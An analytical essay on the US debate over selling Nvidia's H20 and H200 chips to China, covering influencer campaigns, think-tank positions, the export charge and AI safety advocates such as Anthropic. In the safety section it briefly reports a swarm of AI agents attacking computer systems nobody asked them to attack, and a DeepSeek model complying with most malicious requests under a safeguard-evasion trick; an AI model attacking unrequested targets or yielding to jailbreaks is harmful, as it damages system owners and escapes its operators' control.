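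On 15 January, the day after the hearing, conservative influencers began attacking the bill on X. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* collected posts from about a dozen accounts, including those of activist Laura Loomer and Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale. Many of the posts claimed the bill would strip Trump of his authority and give Democrats a veto.

Some of the claims were wrong. One account said that Democrats sponsored the bill, but a Republican had introduced it and every cosponsor at the time was a Republican. Loomer wrote that the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, could use it to approve chip sales to China, but the bill only gives Congress a way to block them. Jeffries could not block sales alone either, because both chambers would have to pass a joint resolution and then get the president's signature or override his veto.

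The posts implied a more serious argument, that a president negotiating with China may want to offer or withhold chips, and congressional review would make his offers less certain. Hawks would answer that the bill is meant to do this, because they don't want chips offered in negotiations.

### Who paid for the posts?

Nobody has shown that the posts were coordinated. Model Republic's evidence was mostly their similar wording. Two accounts used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners", and two typed "AI" with a lower-case L instead of a capital I. That mistake is easy to copy but hard to make by accident, so those accounts probably worked from a shared text. The fact that eight accounts wrote about winning or losing the AI race is weaker evidence, because nearly everyone who discusses chips and China does the same.

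Model Republic suspected Influenceable, a company that pays conservative influencers to post. The Texas Tribune (2023) had reported that the firm recruited young social media figures to promote films and political causes without disclosing the relationship. At least six of the accounts that attacked the bill had apparent links to Influenceable's earlier campaigns, and two of those had disclosed paid partnerships for a film it promoted. Johnston's follow-up the next month, *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, called Influenceable the likely go-between and described similar posts against a Florida bill on data centres.

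That would identify the firm that arranged the posts, but not the client who paid for them. Nvidia had an obvious interest, since the bill threatened its sales and Huang had publicly opposed it. But Transformer reported in March that it was unclear who was behind any campaign and that there was "no evidence Nvidia was involved", though one of its anonymous sources called the posts a "paid influencer campaign". Neither Nvidia nor Influenceable answered Model Republic's questions, and Loomer has strongly denied taking money for posts.

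Model Republic allowed that someone might have circulated talking points that sympathetic accounts used without being paid. The hearing and the new H200 rule had also just put the subject in the news. But the Daily Caller News Foundation quoted Representative Brian Mast, the bill's sponsor, accusing the influencers of taking money and copying "NVIDIA talking points", with the shared spelling error as his evidence. The error supports the charge of copying but doesn't show whose text they copied or whether anyone paid them.

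Sacks, a prominent supporter of the posts, shared one that blamed the bill on "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff, and commented, "Correct."

### From the H20 to the 2026 defence bill

Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add three export control measures aimed at China to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The annual defence bill appealed to them because Congress almost always passes it.

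Conservatives were also divided over this. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) argued in November that Congress should protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. By "clean" he meant a defence bill without the chip provisions. His concern for the industry was closer to Nvidia's argument than to the January posts, which had mostly been about Trump's authority.

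Feith provides the clearest link between the July 2025 letter and the 2026 legislation. By June 2026 he was at the Hudson Institute, and in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) he asked senators to pass the AI OVERWATCH Act along with bills on smuggling, remote access and chipmaking equipment. He still opposed the H200 sales but spent more time on other ways China could get computing power. He cited an estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of its total computing power. He said licensed H200s had added nothing to that total by April 2026, and thought Beijing's resistance might be as much the reason as American rules.

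Feith also answered the claim that export controls push China to develop its own technology. He said China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without facing comparable American controls. These examples show that Beijing doesn't need a ban to pursue self-reliance, but they don't rule out that a ban speeds up the effort, which is what worries Huang.

Others who had opposed H20 sales also opposed H200 sales. Pottinger and Cass did so before Congress. Burnham (2025) wrote for FDD in late December that Washington was abandoning its "winning hand" for fear of a trade dispute. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency who had signed the July letter, told Reuters (Freifeld and Alper) that keeping China dependent on American chips was "a delusion".

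Another signatory, the China specialist James Mulvenon, seems the most likely to have softened. Freifeld and Alper presented him as a hawk who expected the H200 decision to have a limited effect. He told them that any gains would "likely be transitory" because China did not intend to depend on Nvidia in the long run. Any change was small, since he sounded less alarmed but did not say that he now supported the sales. Baker also had much the same view of China's intentions.

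Heritage's and Bannon's positions on the defence bill are harder to determine, because Smith made his appeal before the H200 approval and Bannon's complaints in March were about Huang. National Review's position is clearer, at least on enforcement. In *Nvidia*, Stuttaford (2026) welcomed the administration's November proposals against remote access and smuggled chips as "good (and overdue) news".

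The hawks said less about the payment in 2026 than in 2025. In August 2025 Pottinger, Tobin, Singleton and Sobolik all criticised the 15 per cent payment. In 2026 neither Pottinger nor Cass mentioned the 25 per cent charge in his statement to the House committee, and Feith did not raise it with the Senate. The new charge was a published tariff and looked less like a private deal, which may have made them less inclined to criticise it. They were also asking Congress to stop the sales altogether, and arguing over the size of the charge would not have helped.

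## Deregulatory and free-market think tanks

Some free-market institutes wanted Nvidia to be free to sell the H20 and H200 to China, others wanted to block both chips, and a few wrote mostly about the payment. Every institute covered here that took a position on the payment opposed it, but several took none, including the two that most wanted to stop the sales.

### The charge of crony capitalism

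In the week of 11 August 2025, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote in a post that the H20 deal "reeks of more crony capitalism", meaning an economy in which companies succeed more through government favours than by serving customers. A company that wants an export licence normally has to satisfy officials that the sale is safe, but Nvidia also had to offer the president something he wanted.

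Cato saw the 15 per cent deal as one of several such bargains. In June, Japan's Nippon Steel had won approval to buy US Steel by giving the US government a "golden share" in the company, with a veto over decisions such as moving its headquarters. Apple had promised to invest $600 billion in the United States after Trump threatened a 25 per cent tariff on iPhones made abroad. A week before the chip deal, the White House had announced a 100 per cent tariff on imported chips but exempted companies that were building in the United States, including Nvidia.

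In each case the government had the power to block or tax something, and a company got relief by offering a concession. Cato's economic objection was that only very large companies can make such deals, and that they get their own rules "while everyone else is left to pay the price of protectionism".

AMD got the same terms as Nvidia in the H20 deal, so the deal did not favour Nvidia over its main American rival. But most exporters cannot bargain with a president. Gresser (2025), writing for the centrist Progressive Policy Institute, put the number of export licences granted for military-related technologies in the 2023 financial year at 37,943. He also argued that the government should not earn money from approving sales, so this objection extended beyond the free-market right.

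Clark Packard, a trade researcher at Cato, thought the payment might survive one constitutional test but disliked it as policy. He told Reason that it showed the administration's "fondness for central planning directed by the president himself".

In a section of its post on "national security for sale", Cato also complained that nobody had explained what became of the supercomputer threat officials had cited in April. Cato did not conclude that the chip was dangerous. It argued that the controls had already pushed China to develop capable substitutes, which weakened the case for them. The post made no explicit recommendation on H20 sales, but it left little reason to ban them.

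Cato overstated part of that argument when it wrote that the administration's blacklisting of dozens of Chinese companies in March 2025 had spurred Huawei to bring out the Ascend 910C and its successor. Chips take years to design, so the blacklisting could have affected when Huawei launched them but is unlikely to have affected whether it developed them.

The post cited a *Financial Times* estimate that the government had priced national security at $7.5 billion, although half that was more likely. According to Nvidia's lawyer, the company ended up paying nothing on the H20.

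The libertarian magazine Reason made the same complaint about the H200. *Trump Will Let Nvidia Sell Chips to China* (2025), published two days after the December announcement, said the government's 25 per cent cut "reeks of crony capitalism". The article also opposed export bans, arguing that Chinese companies that could not buy from Nvidia would spend their money on Chinese chips.

### Why selling permission weakens the next warning

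Jeffrey Westling, who directs technology policy at the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, was less troubled by the sale itself. In *Trump's Political Tax on Nvidia Chips to China*, he wrote that letting Nvidia sell the H20 did not necessarily raise concerns "in isolation". He argued that tight controls could send foreign customers to other suppliers, and that any added security risk might be worth accepting if a trade deal secured rare earths, which the United States needs for its security.

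The payment changed his view of the decision. He thought officials either had exaggerated the danger in April or were willing to ignore a real danger for gain. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the evidence behind a security control is often secret, and legislators and judges usually have to trust the government's word.

Westling's example was TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Congress banned it mainly on security grounds, and he wrote that the law survived a free speech challenge only because the risk was so serious. The administration then declined to enforce the ban. He argued that if officials keep dropping security warnings when a deal is available, Congress may ignore the next warning even if it is true.

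This has not happened with chips. In 2026 lawmakers proposed more controls on sales to China, and some wanted to review the licences themselves. They seem to still believe in the danger but to have lost trust in the administration's willingness to act on it. That fits Westling's other advice, that Congress should be wary of giving the White House more authority.

His distinction between magnets and money needs some defence, since the government might accept either in return for running a risk. The best defence is that American factories need the magnets to finish weapons and cars, so the trade sets one security interest against another, while the payment only raises revenue. The hawks' objection that the trade invites China to ask for more still applies.

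The American Action Forum does not appear to have taken a position on the H200 or the AI OVERWATCH Act, but it opposed an earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting. Its paper *The GAIN AI Act in Context* argued that American startups and universities lacked chips because they couldn't afford them, and that giving them priority would not lower the price. It called for "narrow, evidence-based export controls" aimed at clear security threats. The January 2026 rule on the H200 included a similar test of American supply, to which the same objection would apply.

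### Is a charge better than a ban?

Many of these critics thought the H20 control was unnecessary or doubtful, yet they attacked a deal that loosened it. Whether that makes sense depends on what the government would have done without the payment.

Suppose the H20 is harmless and sells for $11,500, the price the Institute for Progress uses. Suppose also, for illustration, that each chip costs Nvidia $5,500 to make and deliver.

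| Policy | Nvidia's profit per chip | Government's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sale | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| 15 per cent charge | $4,275 | $1,725 | $6,000 |
| Ban | $0 | $0 | $0 |

For this one sale, the charge is clearly better than the ban because Nvidia makes money, the customer gets a chip and the Treasury gets $1,725. The case is even stronger for the H20s Nvidia already had in stock, because it had paid to make them and had few other buyers.

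The charge does more harm when profit margins are thin. A company that spends $9,000 to make a chip and sells it for $10,000 would owe $1,500 and lose $500, so it would not sell at all. The Tax Policy Center said that export taxes in general limit sales abroad, which works against Trump's aim of expanding American manufacturing.

A charge may also last longer than a ban. A company shut out of a large market will lobby hard to get back in, while one that has bought its way in has less to complain about, and the government would lose revenue by letting it off. Suppose a ban would have lasted a year and Nvidia could have sold the same number of chips every year. The ban costs Nvidia $6,000 for each chip it could have sold in that year, and the charge costs it $1,725 for each one in every year. After about three and a half years, the charge has cost Nvidia more. (The country loses less than Nvidia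 does, because the Treasury keeps the money.)

The H20 ban lasted three months before the government promised licences, and it demanded the 15 per cent payment afterwards. On that timeline, the government had already promised to allow the sales without a payment, so the critics were right to treat it as a new burden. A defender could answer that the government had not yet issued the licences when the payment was agreed. According to the Tax Policy Center, Trump and Huang agreed on the payment on 6 August, and the Commerce Department approved the licences two days later.

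The critics have a weaker case on the H200, which was barred until Trump announced the approval and the charge together. If the realistic alternative was a continued ban, someone who thinks the chip is harmless should prefer a sale with the charge to no sale, even while arguing that the charge should be dropped.

Bessent suggested similar deals in other industries, and the balance changes again for products that companies can already export freely. If the government began restricting harmless goods so that it could sell permission to export them, every dollar it collected would be a new cost to exporters, who would otherwise face no restriction. For a free-market institute, that danger could easily outweigh the gain on one chip. The administration has not yet extended the charge in this way, so the harm the critics foresaw remains a risk.

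If the chips are dangerous, a charge is worse than a ban because the danger remains. Economists favour charges for some harms, such as pollution, but the charge is supposed to match the damage, and Trump and Huang reached 15 and 25 per cent by haggling. A weapons laboratory might also want the chips more than other buyers do, so a higher price would be less likely to deter it. Nvidia has absorbed the tariff on the H200, so the tariff has not deterred anyone.

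### Institutes that favoured selling

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which is friendlier than Cato to public support for industry, made the fullest case for the sales. In May, ITIF (2025) objected to the new H20 restriction but agreed that the government should keep advanced chips out of China's military systems. ITIF's *Allowing Nvidia's H20 Sales to China Strengthens U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) welcomed the reversal on 15 July. In December, ITIF supported the H200 sales and opposed the 25 per cent charge.

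ITIF's May article described the H20 as comparable to the H100, with slightly more memory. That is fair for memory, but the American Action Forum put the H20's computing power at 15 per cent of the H100's. The comparison also weakens ITIF's argument, since the government had already barred the H100 from China.

By December ITIF was arguing that China did not need the H200. It wrote that China had about a quarter of the world's computing capacity, against 44 per cent for the United States, and that several years of building data centres had left China with a surplus. It also cited Huang and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had said that electricity was a bigger bottleneck than chips. China has been adding power faster than it expects its data centres to use it.

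Yet in the same article, ITIF wrote that Chinese companies had strong demand for H200s. Both statements can be true if China has plenty of data centre space but too few good chips to fill it. H200 sales would then supply the chips China lacks, which is what critics object to.

ITIF also thought that comparing single chips understated Huawei's capabilities, because Huawei competes by linking large numbers of weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's rival system has 72 Blackwells. Each 910C performs about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and each Blackwell about 4,500 trillion, so Huawei's system has about 1.8 times the computing power of Nvidia's. But it needs more than five times as many chips, and Huawei can't make enough to meet demand.

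ITIF supported the sales because it wanted Chinese money to go to American chipmakers, which would spend it on research. It objected to the charge because the government was taking a quarter of that money. It said the administration should use trade talks to win access to the Chinese market "rather than demanding a cut of revenue". This advice has held up well, since Chinese restrictions limited H200 sales far more than the American charge did.

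Other free-market writers focused on the export controls. Mark Dalton, a former Navy planner who works on technology policy at the R Street Institute, which favours limited government, argued for looser rules on chips more advanced than the H20. In R Street's *Trump takes a new cut of American tech profits*, he said that controls gave Chinese companies "an imperative" to develop their own versions, which could then become standard in other countries that buy Chinese technology. He admitted that the idea "sounds unintuitive". His remarks did not cover the payment, and R Street does not appear to have taken a position on the H200 announcement or the AI OVERWATCH Act.

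Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, asked, "Why are we protecting Chinese companies from competition?" He objected to restrictions that went further than necessary to stop China from developing its own chip manufacturing. His position would still allow controls on chipmaking machines, which many hawks also want. Chilson's argument, like Huang's version of it, is weakest for the H200, because Huawei cannot yet match that chip.

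Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian group, quoted Chilson in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* and described the legal and security objections to the H20 deal, without saying whether she would have approved it. She suggested that smuggling might make the deal easier for some to accept, citing a report that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Trump tightened controls. The reasoning is that if China gets chips anyway, the United States may as well earn something from them. But smuggled chips cost more and come without Nvidia's support, so export controls can still slow China down even when some chips get through.

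The Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University, does not appear to have published a position on the chips, the payment or the bill.

Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, made the clearest case against the AI OVERWATCH Act. Its analyst Mario Ottero argued in *Say no to veto* (Washington Examiner, 26 March 2026) that a congressional veto over chip licences would make American companies unreliable suppliers. Leading American chipmakers earn about two-thirds of their revenue abroad, he wrote, and need that money to pay for research. Nvidia spent more than $12 billion on research and development in 2025. He thought Congress could instead oversee the licences through hearings and classified briefings.

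The two-thirds figure overstates what the bill puts at risk. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, the review covers exports to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro regime in Venezuela, so sales to Europe, Japan or the Gulf would not need review. China accounted for 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, by the American Action Forum's figures, and much less once the restrictions tightened.

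Ottero's point about reliability is better. A foreign government choosing a chip supplier may worry that Congress could add its country to the list later, even if relations are friendly now. But the administration did at least as much to create that worry when it reversed its H20 policy within months, without any action by Congress.

### Chip-industry donors to ITIF

ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Nvidia among the donors that gave more than $10,000 in its past financial year. The list also includes Intel, Qualcomm, Texas Instruments, Samsung, Infineon, TSMC and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group. ITIF does not publish how much each donor gave.

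ITIF favoured the H200 sale and opposed the charge, a position close to ideal for Nvidia. ITIF's donor list also includes Anthropic, whose chief executive is among the best-known opponents of the sales, and several large cloud companies that compete with Chinese buyers for chips. Michael Brown, an ITIF affiliate, signed the July 2025 letter against the H20. The donations are a good reason to check ITIF's figures, but they don't show that Nvidia bought its conclusions.

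ITIF does not appear to have responded specifically to criticism of its chip funding, though it describes itself as independent. Its World Economic Forum profile refers to an internal code of ethics that includes "independence from external direction or bias".

Many think tanks don't name their donors, so ITIF's openness makes it easier to question than institutes that may have similar backers.

### Light rules for AI, strict rules for chips

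The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, and the Institute for Progress both want the government to interfere less with American innovators, but they also want it to stop Nvidia from selling advanced chips to China.

On 17 September 2025, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Trump's Misguided Chips Deal With China* said that approving H20 sales to China "could not be more misguided". It called access to the best AI hardware America's "one undeniable advantage" over China, and put the American share of the world's AI supercomputing at nearly 75 per cent. It argued that this lead is fragile because most of the computing power that AI will use in the 2030s does not exist yet, so a country with a small share today could still build most of it.

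That reasoning supports controls on future chips more than on the H20, which will be obsolete by the 2030s. The H20 would help Chinese companies run AI services now and earn money to expand. The foundation did stress this use, calling the chip "formidable for deploying AI models to users".

The Institute for Progress had called on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to block H20 shipments immediately and extend the controls to chips designed for inference. In December 2025 it warned that large H200 sales would erode the American lead in computing power. Its paper *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) examined whether H200s made for China would take chips from American buyers.

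These views are compatible because the two institutes count different companies as the American AI industry. ITIF and Ottero mostly had in mind chipmakers, which sell to China, while the Institute for Progress was thinking of AI developers and cloud companies, which compete with China. It argued that a large lead in computing power lets the United States support more AI companies. Chinese cloud companies with H200s could take customers from American ones, including in other countries if China bought more chips than it needed at home.

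On this view, regulating AI developers hinders American innovation, while restricting chip exports helps it by holding back rivals without limiting American companies' freedom to develop AI at home. Nvidia loses sales under export restrictions, but the institutes accept this because they expect the wider industry to gain more.

In its December article, Reason cited an Institute for Progress study that projected a strong American advantage in chipmaking through 2027, but it reached the opposite conclusion from the institute. The institute argued for withholding chips because China's manufacturing was too weak to replace them. Reason thought that withholding them would give China a stronger incentive to improve its manufacturing. They disagree about how much faster China would build factories under a ban, given that Beijing is already spending heavily to build them.

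Strict chip controls also require more government intervention than either institute usually favours. The Institute for Progress wanted Nvidia to investigate suspicious customers, BIS to encourage location-tracking technology for chips, and a technical team in government to forecast threats from AI. The institute probably accepts these measures because they fall on a few hardware companies rather than thousands of software developers. Nvidia could still reasonably call them heavy regulation.

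The Foundation for American Innovation later supported legislation. Chalfant (2026), in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, reported that it wrote to House leaders on 27 August 2026 with American Compass and Heritage Action. The groups wanted the final defence bill to include the AI OVERWATCH Act and two related measures, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which the Senate had put in its version. They called it "dangerous and shortsighted" to let adversaries buy the chips and tools they need to challenge American dominance. Heritage Action is the lobbying arm of the Heritage Foundation, so Heritage's campaign against the H200 had by then extended to the defence bill.

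The Institute for Progress does not appear to have endorsed or opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act. Neither institute seems to have taken a position on the 15 per cent payment, which matters much less to someone who opposes the sale.

The table compares the institutes that took a position on at least one chip, the payment or the bill.

| Institute | H20 sales | H200 sales | Payment | AI OVERWATCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
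| Cato Institute | Doubted the danger | None found | Against | None found |
| Reason | None found | For | Against | None found |
| American Action Forum | Defensible without the payment | None found | Against | None found |
| ITIF | For | For | Against | None found |
| R Street Institute | For looser controls generally | None found | None found | None found |
| Abundance Institute | Against broad controls | None found | None found | None found |
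| Americans for Prosperity | None found | None found | None found | Against |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Against | None found | None found | For |
| Institute for Progress | Against | Against | None found | None found |

The entries for R Street and the Abundance Institute are each based on one staff member's comments to the press, and the entry for Americans for Prosperity is based on an analyst's article.

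### After the payment became a tariff

Opposition to the payment was quieter after January 2026, when the government began collecting it as an import tariff. The change addressed part of the crony capitalism complaint, because the tariff has a published rate and applies to any chip that fits its description, whoever makes it. But officials still decide which companies get licences, and the commerce secretary can add exemptions.

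Reason remained firmly opposed. Its *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026), published six days after the proclamation, described the tariff as an export tax and a "constitutional workaround". The Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank rather than a libertarian one, also wrote in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that the tariff and the licensing rule together "effectively" imposed a 25 per cent export fee.

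Reason also pointed to a new trade deal with Taiwan, under which Taiwanese companies building chip factories in the United States could import 2.5 times their planned American capacity duty-free during construction. Reason thought H200s bound for China might escape the tariff this way, which would have turned the tariff into a reward for investing in America. Nvidia has since told investors that every H200 in the programme is subject to the tariff, so the loophole does not seem to have helped the company.

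ITIF softened its tone in January. In December it had said the 25 per cent charge undermined the purpose of the sales, comparing it with no charge at all. On 16 January ITIF (2026) still said that tariffs were the wrong way to rebuild American chipmaking, but its vice president Stephen Ezell welcomed the "restraint" of a tariff limited to chips for re-export to China. He was comparing it with the administration's threatened tariff on all imported chips, which would have raised costs across American industry. The two statements are compatible, but the second put much less pressure on the administration to drop the charge.

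Packard continued Cato's general opposition to tariffs in testimony to a House subcommittee in 2026. He argued that the administration had shown it knew tariffs were harmful by exempting the chips that American AI companies need from its chip tariff. He said the inputs that matter most to the country were "the ones we have chosen not to tax". He did not discuss the chips going to China or ask Congress to end the charge on them.

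## AI safety groups and Anthropic

People who work on AI safety worry about what anyone, including Americans, might build with enough chips. The best-known safety advocates in this dispute still wanted to keep the H20 and H200 out of China. One of them, Dario Amodei, is chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers.

### Why safety advocates care who gets chips

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argued that a neck-and-neck race with China would pressure developers in both countries to release models without prudent testing. A developer that stops to test a model gives its rivals time to catch up. Governments might also delay safety rules for fear of falling behind.

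If an American developer needs six months to find and fix a dangerous fault in a new model, it can do the work with an 18-month lead over China and still be a year ahead. With a three-month lead, it has to fall behind or skip some of the work. Anthropic estimated the actual American lead at several months or more, and thought tighter chip controls and action against the copying of American models could stretch it to between 12 and 24 months.

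A lead over China leads to more caution only if American developers choose to use it for that. They also compete with one another, and chip controls do not change that. A company with an American rival three months behind faces the same pressure to move quickly, however far behind China is.

Safety advocates also focus on chips because governments can count them. Anyone who has a model's parameters can copy them, and research ideas spread through papers and job changes, but a large training run needs many physical chips from a few manufacturers. Specialists call governing AI through chips "compute governance". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes American policy, names the idea as one of two main sources of the current export controls.

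Efforts to count the chips in China have not gone well so far. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up there. Chinese developers also use distillation, which trains a model on a better model's answers and takes far less computing power than starting from scratch. Amodei wrote in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic that distillation could bring China to within a few months of the leading American models but not past them. If he is right, limiting chips does more to stop China from taking the lead than to stop it from following closely.

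The remaining reason for withholding chips concerns AI safety more than China. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or that its developers can't control, is dangerous wherever it runs, and American regulators can't inspect Chinese laboratories. Amodei argued that withholding chips helps "indirectly" by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law.

Anthropic's paper offered some evidence that Chinese safeguards are weaker. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

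These figures are a fair reason to worry about Chinese models, but American models have caused trouble too. In the 2026 incident that most alarmed Amodei, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that organised the July 2025 experts' letter, had been campaigning against the H20 since the spring. On 11 April 2025 it wrote to the Commerce Department asking for controls on the chip. Carson (2025), the group's president, wanted officials to act quickly enough to stop Nvidia from filling China's rush orders, and to set a clear timetable so that Nvidia could adjust its production.

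The government had told Nvidia two days before the letter that it would need a licence, so the letter can't have prompted the decision. When the Commerce Department confirmed the restriction the following Tuesday, ARI's executive director, Eric Gastfriend, called it "a smart move", MacKenzie reported for the group in *ARI Applauds Decision to Restrict H20s*.

In April, ARI told officials that restricting the H20 would give them extra leverage in their trade dispute with China, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges Commerce to Restrict H20 Chip Exports*. A restriction gives leverage only if the government is prepared to lift it, yet ARI protested when the administration lifted this one in July as part of its trade talks.

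Commenting on the July letter, Carson said that approving the H20 "lifts the bottleneck holding back China's development of advanced AI". Nobody from five other groups that work on AI risk signed it: the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, Encode and ControlAI. Their absence is only weak evidence of their views, because the letter was for signatories with a background in national security.

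After senators introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers first, Americans for Responsible Innovation said export policy should prioritize American developers and allies. Later in 2025, Carson asked congressional committee chairs to hold a hearing on the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. He cited a recent criminal case against two Chinese nationals and copied senior Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren and Gregory Meeks.

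By January 2026 Trump had approved H200 sales to China, and ARI was supporting the AI OVERWATCH Act. Before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on the bill, the group gave Republican members a fact sheet answering arguments against it. Two of its points, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, were that China had admitted it could not beat the United States in AI without better chips, and that the bill would help Trump's AI Action Plan by speeding up exports to allies.

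The first point has some support, since prominent Chinese engineers and commentators have described the shortage openly, though the Chinese government itself had not admitted it. The second was well chosen, because conservative influencers had spent the previous week telling Republicans that the bill was an attack on Trump, and ARI could show that part of it advanced his own plan. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2, but other groups also lobbied for it, so it is hard to say how much the fact sheet contributed.

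Neither those points nor the July letter concerned AI safety in the narrow sense. The letter did not mention that developers might lose control of an AI system. ARI was trying to persuade Republicans with arguments they already accepted.

### Amodei's case, from DeepSeek to the H200

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones at lower cost, and many people concluded that chip controls had failed. Amodei published an essay arguing the opposite. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on a forum popular with safety researchers, quotes his estimate that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a while.

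Around the same time, Amodei told ChinaTalk that opponents of American safety laws were "absolutely correct" to argue that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. This concession helps explain his later statements about chips. He wants rules that would slow American developers, so he needs another way to hold China back while they comply.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei used his sharpest language about the H200 approval. In Davos on 20 January 2026, he told Bloomberg that shipping the chips would be "a big mistake" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (*Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). This comparison has the same weakness as Matt Pottinger's comparison with submarine technology.

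In June, Amodei gave a more careful account in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which grouped chip controls with transparency laws as measures that "preserve optionality" by keeping choices open while the risks are still unclear. He called the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, a related bill on chipmaking equipment, "a good first step". He also objected to treating AI as a branch of trade policy that aims to spread American technology as widely as possible, a goal close to David Sacks's earlier measure of success.

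Anthropic favours exporting American AI to friendly countries, and in its May paper it responds to the claim that sales to China hold Huawei back. In the paper's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Huawei sells its older chips around the developing world. It can spare them because Chinese developers are using American chips bought under licence, smuggled in or rented abroad. So selling H200s to China could free Huawei chips for export.

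The mechanism is plausible, but it depends on large shipments. H200 shipments to China have been tiny, and in September 2026 Huawei still could not meet domestic demand. Anthropic's priorities reflect this. The paper lists smuggling, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment as loopholes that Washington should close, but not the H200 licences.

In September 2026 Amodei went further and called for the whole industry to slow down, setting out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, and democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The second step addresses competition among American developers, a problem that a lead over China can't solve. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing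 calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei also asked Washington in the essay to "not sell powerful AI chips" to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

By December Amodei was also counting on chip controls to slow AI development worldwide. In early 2025 he had defended them as a way to keep democracies ahead. He said a temporary halt to AI development might be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted that such a deal would last. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reported that he preferred a mix of national regulation, chip export controls, limits on distillation and better safeguards, which together might gain a year or two for safety research.

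### Objections from people who share the worry

Some people who fear advanced AI think this approach makes it more dangerous. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive step looks threatening to a rival, which responds in kind, and both end up in an arms race that neither wanted. On this view, the United States withholds chips to stay safely ahead, Beijing concludes that Washington means to keep it down, and both sides cut corners on safety.

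Beijing's response to the September essay gave this some support. A foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quoted Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society. If Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

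Anthropic responds that China will be more willing to cooperate if the United States is well ahead. Amodei has also argued that China has its own reasons to keep AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons, so it might agree to safety testing whatever it thinks of chip policy. Trump and Xi were still due to discuss AI governance that month, despite the remaining chip controls.

But a slowdown that both sides could verify is harder to achieve than talks. It would probably require foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres, and Beijing has less reason to admit them if it thinks their government wants China to lose. Anthropic's answer also assumes that a country that is behind will bargain, when it might prefer to wait until it has enough chips of its own.

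Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI risk, takes a position between the two. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he agreed with Amodei about export controls but thought that an "aggressively adversarial framing" would not lead to good outcomes. This seems right, because a government can refuse to sell a chip without announcing that it intends to dominate the buyer. But Beijing also objects to the controls themselves, so a politer refusal would solve only part of the problem.

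Another objection is that China learns to manage without American chips under export controls. Outside the safety community, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress, since engineers with few chips were learning to use them more efficiently. For someone worried about AI risk, that would be bad in two ways. China would depend less on American chips, and everyone would have learned to build powerful models with less hardware, which would make those models harder to control by counting chips.

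In its May paper, Anthropic replied that Beijing had begun its main programmes for chip independence years before the controls. It also argued that finding more efficient methods takes many experiments, which need chips, so a developer with more chips should find more of these methods. It cited a forecast that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

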